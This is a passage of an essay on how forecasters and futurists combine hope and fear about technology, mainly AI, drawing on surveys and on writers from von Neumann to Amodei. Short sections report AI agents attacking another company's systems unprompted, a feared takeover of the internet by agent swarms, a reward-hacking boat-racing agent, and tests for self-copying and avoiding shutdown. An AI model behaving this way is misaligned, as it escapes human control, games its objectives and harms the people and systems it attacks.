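An optimist who expects others to deal with the danger has less reason to deal with it herself, but her confidence is justified only while few people share it. Suppose the engineer announces a 40% risk, and everyone who takes the warning at face value makes an effort of 0.8. If the whole town does so, the risk falls to 8%. If half the town does nothing because they expect their neighbours to act, the total effort is only 0.4 and the risk is 24%. If everyone leaves it to the neighbours, the risk remains 40%.

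Not everyone responds like this. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who help when they think a common good is in peril and others aren't helping, from "trackers", who help if they expect others to. Hearing that others are helping makes hermits less likely to help and trackers more likely to. Pessimism about other people is what harms a group of trackers, because if they all expect one another to do nothing, none of them will help.

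Rules and publicity can make people behave more like trackers. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so each new member gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join. Before 2000, American trade associations set standards for repairs and reported on progress, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought this monitoring gave organisations a reason to avoid finishing last. Appeals to work together may not be enough. In the climate experiment, they appeared to reduce tree planting, and they cut willingness to share information by up to 12% among the firmest sceptics.

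The engineer can avoid much of the problem by announcing that the risk is 40% if the banks stay as they are and 8% if the town does four-fifths of the job by March. Residents who hear only the 8% may stay at home because they don't know that it depends on people turning up with shovels.

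## What forecasters say when asked about both

Several research groups have asked people about both the chance of disaster and their hopes for technology. Nearly all of these studies concern AI. News reports tend to quote the chance of disaster and leave out the same respondents' hopes, which can mislead readers.

### Hope and fear in the same person

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They were asked to assume that people will eventually build machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing; good on balance; roughly neutral; bad on balance; and extremely bad, such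 as human extinction.

Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

About a third of all the researchers (68% times 48%) were net optimists who saw at least a one in twenty chance of something like extinction. The mix of optimism and pessimism therefore can't be explained by separate groups of cheerful and gloomy researchers. Each person's answers also had to add up to 100%, which kept them within the limits on coherent forecasts.

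The result still doesn't show that researchers hold the combined view. A researcher who gave 40% to good outcomes, 30% to neutral ones and 30% to bad ones would count as a net optimist, even though she doesn't think a good outcome is more likely than not. The question also had no dates, so a researcher who feared extinction in 2040 and another who feared it in 2640 could have given identical answers.

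A much smaller survey did ask about the near term and the long run separately. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 48% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the researchers held both views, and as many as 48% may have. The sample is small, though, and "major risk" could mean anything from a wave of cyberattacks to extinction.

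AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. Asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

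Despite their greater fear, researchers did not generally want AI progress to slow down. Both surveys asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 39% chose faster progress than the current rate and 35% chose slower. In 2024, 34% chose faster and 34% chose slower, although support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Researchers who see a real chance of catastrophe evidently disagree about what to do, perhaps because many of them also see a real chance of a wonderful outcome.

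### Who answers these surveys

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey against this suspicion. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most persuasive evidence is that the median estimate of the risk was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These respondents are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction.

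There may be a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, because people who expected little from AI might have chosen another career. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for people to survey.

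*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University of people attending a debate on AI risk. The survey adapted the extinction question from 2023. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

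### A disagreement about when

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on various dangers spent several months debating the risks with superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

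The tournament's experts and superforecasters apparently both expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. They disagreed most about AI. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with especially different views to find out why people disagree so much. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing, but the two groups hardly moved towards each other. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned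 participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that, including how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

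Their forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The longer period and the wider range of harms both raised the sceptics' figure, so the 30% is not their forecast for extinction alone.

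These answers suggest that the concerned group was at least as hopeful as the sceptics about what happens after 2100. If at least 20 points of the concerned group's 40% fall before 2100, the chance of such a disaster later, given none before then, is at most 25% (20 ÷ 80). The sceptics spread their 30% fairly evenly over the thousand years, which leaves a chance of about 28% after 2100.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
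|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Any of the wider harms after 2100, if none comes before | at most 25% | about 28% |

The concerned group's forecasts therefore fit a time of perils. The sceptics' forecasts are closer to the reverse of the combined view, because they expect a safe century followed by a less certain millennium. The last row combines medians from different questions, so its three-point difference is too small to matter. Even so, a person's estimate of the danger this century is a poor guide to their outlook for the next thousand years.

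These 22 people don't represent any wider group. The institute chose them because they disagreed. It found the concerned participants through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. Many participants on both sides said they had no confident view of such distant events.

Some of their disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out when humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that they had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future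 are usually wrong, even when a prediction requires them.

### How faster progress changes both forecasts

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, it asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of the public. Even so, 68.4% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

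The Forecasting Research Institute's next two surveys covered catastrophe and then benefits. In both, the institute asked panellists to imagine slow or rapid progress in AI by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines the experts' median forecasts from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

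| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Forecasters expect both greater benefits and greater risks if progress is rapid. In their forecasts, rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%, but also adds ten years to American life expectancy and prevents more than a million deaths a year from the three diseases. The median expert also expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. At that rate, incomes would double about every 14 years, compared with every 35 years at the recent rate of 2%.

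A person's hopes and fears may therefore both depend on how fast she expects AI to advance. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 10% chance and accepted the table's figures would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8% and expect Americans to live to 86. If she raised that chance to 90%, the risk would rise to 9.2% and life expectancy to 94. Changing her mind only about the speed of progress would make her both more worried and more hopeful. This may partly explain why the combined view is common among people who expect powerful AI soon.

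It is hard to say whether the benefits the median expert forecasts outweigh the danger. Raising the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of today's 8 billion people by 8 percentage points means 64 million more expected deaths. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would save about 58 million lives over 50 years. The two numbers are close, but the calculation treats medians as averages and leaves out much on both sides. It counts the deaths of only a tenth of humanity, while the catastrophe would kill more than that and might kill everyone. It also counts only three diseases, while the ten extra years of life in the table would come from progress against many other causes of death.

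The forecasts of benefits also offer only limited support for optimism if a good future means one in which people are satisfied and free. The Gallup World Poll asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average in 2025 was 5.44. Most groups on the panel expected it to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. If AI progress was rapid, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies with the largest economies today would become authoritarian by 2040.

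The panel's forecasts also stop at 2100, and most stop much earlier. They can support optimism about medicine and economic growth in this century, but anyone who expects people to flourish in the year 3000 needs other evidence.

### Medians are not people

The table doesn't show any one expert's combined views. The expert who gave the median answer on catastrophe may have been unusually pessimistic about life expectancy, or may not have answered the later survey.

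Even the medians from a single question may not add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which 524 researchers gave probabilities for the same five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 75% and leave a quarter of the probability unassigned.

Averages can hide disagreement. If ten people put the risk of catastrophe at 10% on average, all ten may have said 10%, or one may have said 100% and the other nine zero. The group appears to have mixed expectations in both cases, but its members can have them only in the first. The mean of 18.3% and median of 10% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey suggest that a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.

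To see how a person's beliefs fit together, researchers have to compare that person's answers with one another. The 2023 survey reported how many net optimists also feared extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each panellist's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as a share of her estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total danger to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Comparing each panellist's fears with her hopes in a similar way would show directly how many experts hold the combined view.

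### What counts as a catastrophe

News reports often describe very different events as catastrophes. The table lists some of the events that forecasters have considered.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress (median expert) |
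| Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median AI expert), 0.38% (median superforecaster) |
| Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | 5% in 2023, 10% in 2024 (median AI researcher) |

Someone who expects the first event probably isn't seriously pessimistic, since a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a threshold between the first two rows. It reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. Its examples of catastrophic outcomes are over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. An outcome could therefore qualify without killing anyone, and an expert could expect several such outcomes while remaining confident about humanity's long-run future.

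The last row is ambiguous for a different reason. Permanent loss of power might mean slavery or a comfortable life in a world run by machines. A researcher who would welcome the comfortable life could count it as a loss of human power in one answer and as a good outcome in another.

### How wording moves small probabilities

The 2023 survey gave random groups of respondents different questions about extinction, and the results show how much the wording matters. Asked directly about extinction or permanent loss of power from AI, researchers gave an average probability of 16.2%. When they divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes, they gave extremely bad ones an average of only 9%. The second figure should if anything be higher, since it covers every extremely bad outcome and assumes that people build the most powerful kind of AI. The doctors who judged a heart patient's prospects made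 a similar error, giving higher probabilities when they considered one outcome at a time.

Another group of researchers estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or permanent loss of power. This can't be more likely than AI causing those outcomes in any way. Yet 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader question. Another version of the question covered only the next hundred years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit. The researchers may have thought nearly all the danger would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

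Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A question can make a remote possibility seem more real, but researchers were free to answer zero. AI Impacts also argues that even rough guesses are useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

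Many people also find it hard to express very small probabilities. AI Impacts discusses the suspicion that someone who answers 5% may mean something like 0.01%. The Forecasting Research Institute found evidence for this during its 2022 tournament, when it tested ways of asking members of the public about extinction. When it asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, and gave examples of rare events, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million.

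In the survey, a third of researchers were hopeful but saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. If many of them wrote 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", the survey result is too high an estimate of how many hold the combined view. The 26% who gave at least 25% in 2024 are harder to explain this way, since few people would write 25% when they meant almost no chance.

### Waiting for the results

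Even in 2100, the outcome may provide little evidence about which group was right. The sceptics put the probability that AI will cause no existential catastrophe by then at 99.88%, and the concerned group put it at 80%. If no catastrophe occurs, the result would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1, so someone who had thought both groups equally likely to be right would become only 56% confident in the sceptics. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by about 167 to 1, but it might leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts.

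The 22 participants in the institute's project therefore looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of their top questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to a top question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

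In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This somewhat weakens the superforecasters' reasons for calm, to the extent that they assumed slow progress. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

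## How futurists have combined the two, and the charges against them

Surveys record the probabilities people give but seldom their reasons. Six writers, working between 1955 and 2026, have described both their fears and their hopes at some length. They reconcile the two in different ways, and some of the older forecasts can now be checked.

### John von Neumann

In 1955 Fortune magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine their country in 1980. According to The Free Press, the contributors included the chief justice and a presidential candidate, and most expected a fabulous future. Von Neumann was the exception, and Fortune's editors called his outlook "constructive pessimism".

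In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology was running out of room. Since the eighteenth century, industrial societies had coped with each increase in their power by spreading over more territory. By 1955 their weapons and industries could affect the whole Earth, so they had nowhere left to spread. He expected the resulting crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He thought it would be presumptuous to say firmly whether it would lead to war, and he gave no probabilities.

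He hoped that in the same few decades nuclear reactions might make energy as free as air, automatic machines would run much of industry, and people would learn to control the climate. But he also feared some of these inventions. Scientists who knew how to prevent hurricanes would also know something about climatic warfare, which he thought might be even more awful than nuclear war.

Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints von Neumann's essay with comments on how its forecasts turned out. He was right about automation and the explosive growth of communication. But electricity still isn't free, and scientists still can't predict the detailed effects of deliberately changing the climate, which he had expected them to do fairly soon. The superpowers reached 1980 without the direct war he had feared.

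In the closing passage, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reproduces, he wrote that people have faced "similar tests before" and seem to have "a congenital ability to come through". This was his reason for expecting humanity to survive, but it is weak even on his own account. If earlier societies passed their tests by expanding, and expansion is no longer possible, their success is little evidence that people will pass the next one. His advice to make a long series of small, correct decisions doesn't depend on that record, so his optimism is more convincing as advice than as a forecast.

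### Herman Kahn

Herman Kahn was a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that any nuclear war would be terrible but some would be much worse than others. He illustrated this with rough estimates of how long the American economy would take to recover.

| Americans killed | Years to recover |
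|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so the war in the last row would have killed almost nine in ten of them. Kahn thought that most survivors of a nuclear war and their descendants could still have "normal and happy lives", especially if the government built shelters and stored supplies beforehand. He doubted that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for several decades, though he didn't claim that war was likely in any particular year.

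In 1976 Herman Kahn published *The Next 200 Years* with William Brown and Leon Martel. They expected that by 2176 the world would have 15 billion people with an average income of $20,000 in mid-1970s dollars, up from about $1,300 in 1976. They said the population figure could be off by a factor of two and the income figure by a factor of three.

Kahn's two books are consistent because he thought the United States could recover from a nuclear war. By his estimates, even if the worst war in his table had happened in 1976, the country would have recovered by 2076, with a century left in his forecast to grow rich.

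His economic forecast is on track so far. It requires income per person to grow by about 1.4% a year, and world income per person has grown at about that rate, roughly doubling in fifty years. His population forecast looks too high, since the United Nations now expects a peak of just over 10 billion in the 2080s, though that peak is within the margin he allowed.

Kahn's recovery table is untested because no nuclear war has happened, and fifty years of peacetime growth don't show that he was right about what would follow one. The table probably makes recovery look too easy. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, a danger Kahn had not considered.

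### Martin Rees

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave odds of "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive to 2100. The dangers he had in mind included engineered germs, laboratory accidents, AI and nanotechnology (Yetman, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, 2026). He also thought that scientists should get the public's approval before carrying out physics experiments with a remote chance of destroying the planet.

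His hopes are on a much larger scale. At the end of the book, he suggests that what people do this century could decide whether the universe fills with ever more complex life or contains only lifeless matter. He has often called himself a technical optimist and a political pessimist, meaning he trusts scientists to invent wonderful things but doesn't trust governments to manage them.

Rees gives a probability for catastrophe but claims only that a good cosmic future is possible. His 50% concerns "our present civilisation", so it may include disasters from which humanity could recover, though he doesn't base his long-run optimism on recovery. His even odds therefore don't show whether he expects a good long run or only thinks one is worth fighting for.

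### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Rees predicted that an act of bioterror or a "bioerror", meaning an accident with similar effects, would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. He registered the prediction on Long Bets, a website where people bet money for charity on public forecasts. In 2017 Steven Pinker bet $400 against him. Pinker pointed out that nothing like this had ever happened. Bioterrorists had killed five people, all with anthrax sent through the post, and an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66.

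Covid-19 had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, according to Ridley, a science writer who is a friend of both men. That was easily enough casualties, but Rees could win only if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In 2022 the two men agreed to settle the question by the end of 2024. Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said by then that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

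In December 2024 Ridley found that none of the eleven was going to take a position. No such statements arrived before the deadline, so Pinker won on the agreed terms. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, but its judgment came too late and the CIA isn't a public health agency.

The result is very weak evidence about Rees's forecast, because the bet came to depend on what health agencies were willing to announce. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who won the bet, said he was uncertain but would put the probability at 0.6, which means that Rees's forecast was probably right by Pinker's own estimate.

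Even if Rees had clearly won the bet, the result would have supported only part of his pessimism. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, far too few to count as a global catastrophe in the sense used here, and scientists had vaccines against it within a year. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, opened his account of the bet with medicine's successes. Average life expectancy had risen by seven years in a quarter of a century. The world still lost about 2.5 billion years of healthy life every year to illness, disability and early death. He saw that loss as a measure of how much biology might yet achieve, and he places his hopes in the same research that frightens him.

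### Vitalik Buterin

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* in 2023. He expects technology to make the future vastly better than the present, and hopes that people will eventually merge with their machines rather than become their pets. He also thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and notes that, unlike most disasters, it could reach people even on Mars. He has put the chance of this at around 10%.

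He reconciles the two views with a version of the time of perils in which people end the danger by choosing what to invent. He wants them to speed up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls d/acc, for defensive acceleration. Switzerland's mountains have made it easier to defend than to conquer, and he thinks inventors could give the whole world a similar advantage. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop diseases spreading indoors, and software that is much harder to hack.

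Von Neumann would have objected that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would fail within a decade. This is a serious objection to banning dangerous branches of science but a weaker one to Buterin's proposal. An air filter protects people from a virus whoever made it, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use one. Von Neumann's objection is stronger in computer security, because a program that finds weaknesses for their owner to fix will find the same weaknesses for a thief.

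Buterin doubts that defence alone would be enough if superintelligence arrived within a few years. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested building computer hardware so that international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. So he relies on defensive technology for most dangers and on a pause for the greatest one. These proposals are too recent to judge.

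### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei presented the optimistic case first, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 and then achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years, which might include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.

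Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine fifty million geniuses appearing in one country in about 2027, and what a national security adviser would say about it. The country might turn hostile, help terrorists or make a dictator unbeatable. Even if it did none of these, it might put most people out of work or change the world so quickly that society became unstable.

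He writes that if people act "decisively and carefully", the risks can be overcome and "our odds are good". He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

Since then he has made the condition stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down, and gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet, but thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

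Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on people's choices, and that good choices can make it very small. This can be consistent with the 25% chance of disaster he gave in 2025, because a forecast can allow for choices that people haven't made yet. For example, if the risk is 5% when the industry is careful and 45% when it is careless, and each is equally likely, the overall risk is 25%, even though the industry's conduct will make it either 5% or 45%.

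Critics doubt that Amodei's condition is strict enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post, criticizes Amodei's strategy for relying on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute, and compares it to Inspector Clouseau's luck. This criticism is unfair because the essays propose specific safeguards, but if governments reject them, Amodei will have little left except von Neumann's hope that people somehow come through.

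### Jack Clark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called himself both an optimist and "deeply afraid" in an October 2025 speech. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) mainly uses "optimist" for someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful, perhaps soon. By that definition, someone certain that AI would kill everyone could be an optimist. But Clark also said he was optimistic about people's ability to make AI work with them, though he didn't treat success as certain and gave no probabilities.

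Clark illustrated his fear with an experiment that he and Amodei had described in 2016. An AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because it could collect the same points again and again. He thinks developers still face this problem when they train language models to be helpful. He also worried that AI systems had started to write parts of the software used to build their successors.

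Clark sees public fear as part of the solution. He wants ordinary people to demand that AI companies publish what they know about jobs, children's safety and misbehaving systems. He expects a crisis and thinks governments can respond well if they have this information beforehand. His optimism therefore depends on warnings leading people to reduce the danger.

Clark's fear about AI building its successors has held up well. In 2025 he said that AI was not yet improving itself, and asked where it would be in one or two years. Eleven months later, Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Both men are Anthropic founders, so Amodei's agreement isn't independent confirmation.

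Clark also predicted that the discussion would spread from experts to the public, and by September 2026 it had. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes safety concerns as mainstream by then. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, but a White House accord later that month recommended steps similar to Amodei's first proposal, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

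### The charge of interest

Buterin, Amodei and Clark all have money or reputations tied to the technologies they discuss. The charge of self-interest is most serious against company leaders, who can gain from both halves of the combined view. A leader's claim that his product will cure cancer may attract investors, and his warning that it could destroy the world may convince them that it is very powerful.

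Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in the Indian Express, points out that he made his September call for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto reports that some readers dismissed the call as a marketing ploy. A slowdown could also help whoever is already ahead. Two American companies led the field, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

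The usual reply is that a person can profit from a claim and still be right. People with little to gain have also said much the same. Rees doesn't sell AI, and neither do many of the researchers who reported both hopes and fears in surveys. So the combined view can't be only a sales pitch, though a particular statement of it may be.

A leader's warning in an essay is much weaker evidence of sincerity than an action that requires sacrifice. Suppose a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or purely commercial, and that a sincere leader has an 80% chance of issuing the warning and a commercial one a 60% chance. After hearing the warning, she should think him 57% likely to be sincere. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a sincere leader would let independent inspectors publish whatever they find, and a 10% chance that a commercial one would. If she sees him do this and hasn't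 heard the warning, her estimate should rise from 50% to 83%.

Amodei has done at least one thing of this kind. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and he later wrote that the evaluators had begun work. He also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

Self-interest is a better reason to doubt companies' promises than their warnings. A company that warns about its product may benefit from doing so, but it also invites regulation and may lose customers. A promise of cures within ten years does the company no harm until the ten years are over. Yet journalists tend to direct their suspicion at the warnings.

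### The charge of unfalsifiability

A critic may also complain that the combined view can never be proved wrong, because it always puts disaster a decade or two away and abundance after that. If either fails to arrive, a believer can say it is still to come. Von Neumann expected a crisis by 1980 and free energy within a few decades, and seventy years later other writers are making similar forecasts with new dates.

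The complaint is largely correct for some forecasts. If Rees's even odds are spread over the century as a constant yearly risk from 2003, civilisation had an 85% chance of reaching 2026, so its survival so far is almost no evidence against him. Someone who began by giving equal credence to his figure and to the view that there was no danger should now give his figure a credence of 46%, and should still give it 33% if civilisation survives until 2100.

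Bets are one remedy. When Long Bets began, Wired described it as a way to find out which kinds of predictions and people turn out to be reliable. The economist Bryan Caplan bets on the end of the world by having the optimist pay first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he has given Greg Colburn $250. If humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to kill everyone.

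Ignoring interest, these terms are attractive only to someone who thinks the end is more likely than not by 2030. The researcher in the 90/10 case should refuse them, because even if all of her 10% risk fell before 2030, she would expect to pay back $450 for the $250 she received. If Caplan wins, that will be good evidence against extreme pessimists' views but hardly any against hers.

Dated claims about smaller events are more useful. In September 2026 Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. That matches the earliest dates implied by his 2024 essay, so he hasn't pushed the deadline back. He also warned that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet by some point between March and September 2027. Because he claimed only that it could be capable, the absence of a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong, but evaluators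 could test the agents of 2027 on a sealed copy of a network and see how far they got.

Nobody alive today will be able to check a prediction that people will be flourishing in the year 3000. The prediction is still meaningful, but anyone who believes it should be able to say which earlier events would make them doubt it.

### The charge of bias

Some critics suspect that the combination comes from the way people think, whatever the evidence. They can point to two well-known findings in psychology.

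The first comes from construal-level theory, developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people picture distant things more abstractly than near ones. In one of their experiments with Michael Sagristano, published in 2002, participants sorted objects such as a tent and a snorkel into groups for a camping trip. They made fewer, broader groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend. Soderberg and colleagues (2015) combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found that distance had a reliable, medium-sized effect on how abstractly people thought. But Calderon and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce a related finding, that people picture unlikely events more abstractly.

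The economist Robin Hanson has written a lot about this theory on his blog, where he calls the two styles of thought "near" and "far". People notice practical details and obstacles in near mode, while in far mode they think about ideals and simple outlines. That could produce the combined view, because a person would see many things that might go wrong by 2040 but imagine the year 3000 only in general, idealised terms.

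This explanation fits some of the six writers better than others. Kahn's world of 2176 and Rees's living universe are far away and short on detail. But Amodei expects the cures and the dangers in the same decade and describes both in detail. Von Neumann also expected the crisis and free energy within the same few decades. Distance can't explain why a writer hopes for one thing and fears another when both are equally distant. The experiments also mostly compare days with months or years, so they leave open the possibility that 2040 and 3000 both feel far.

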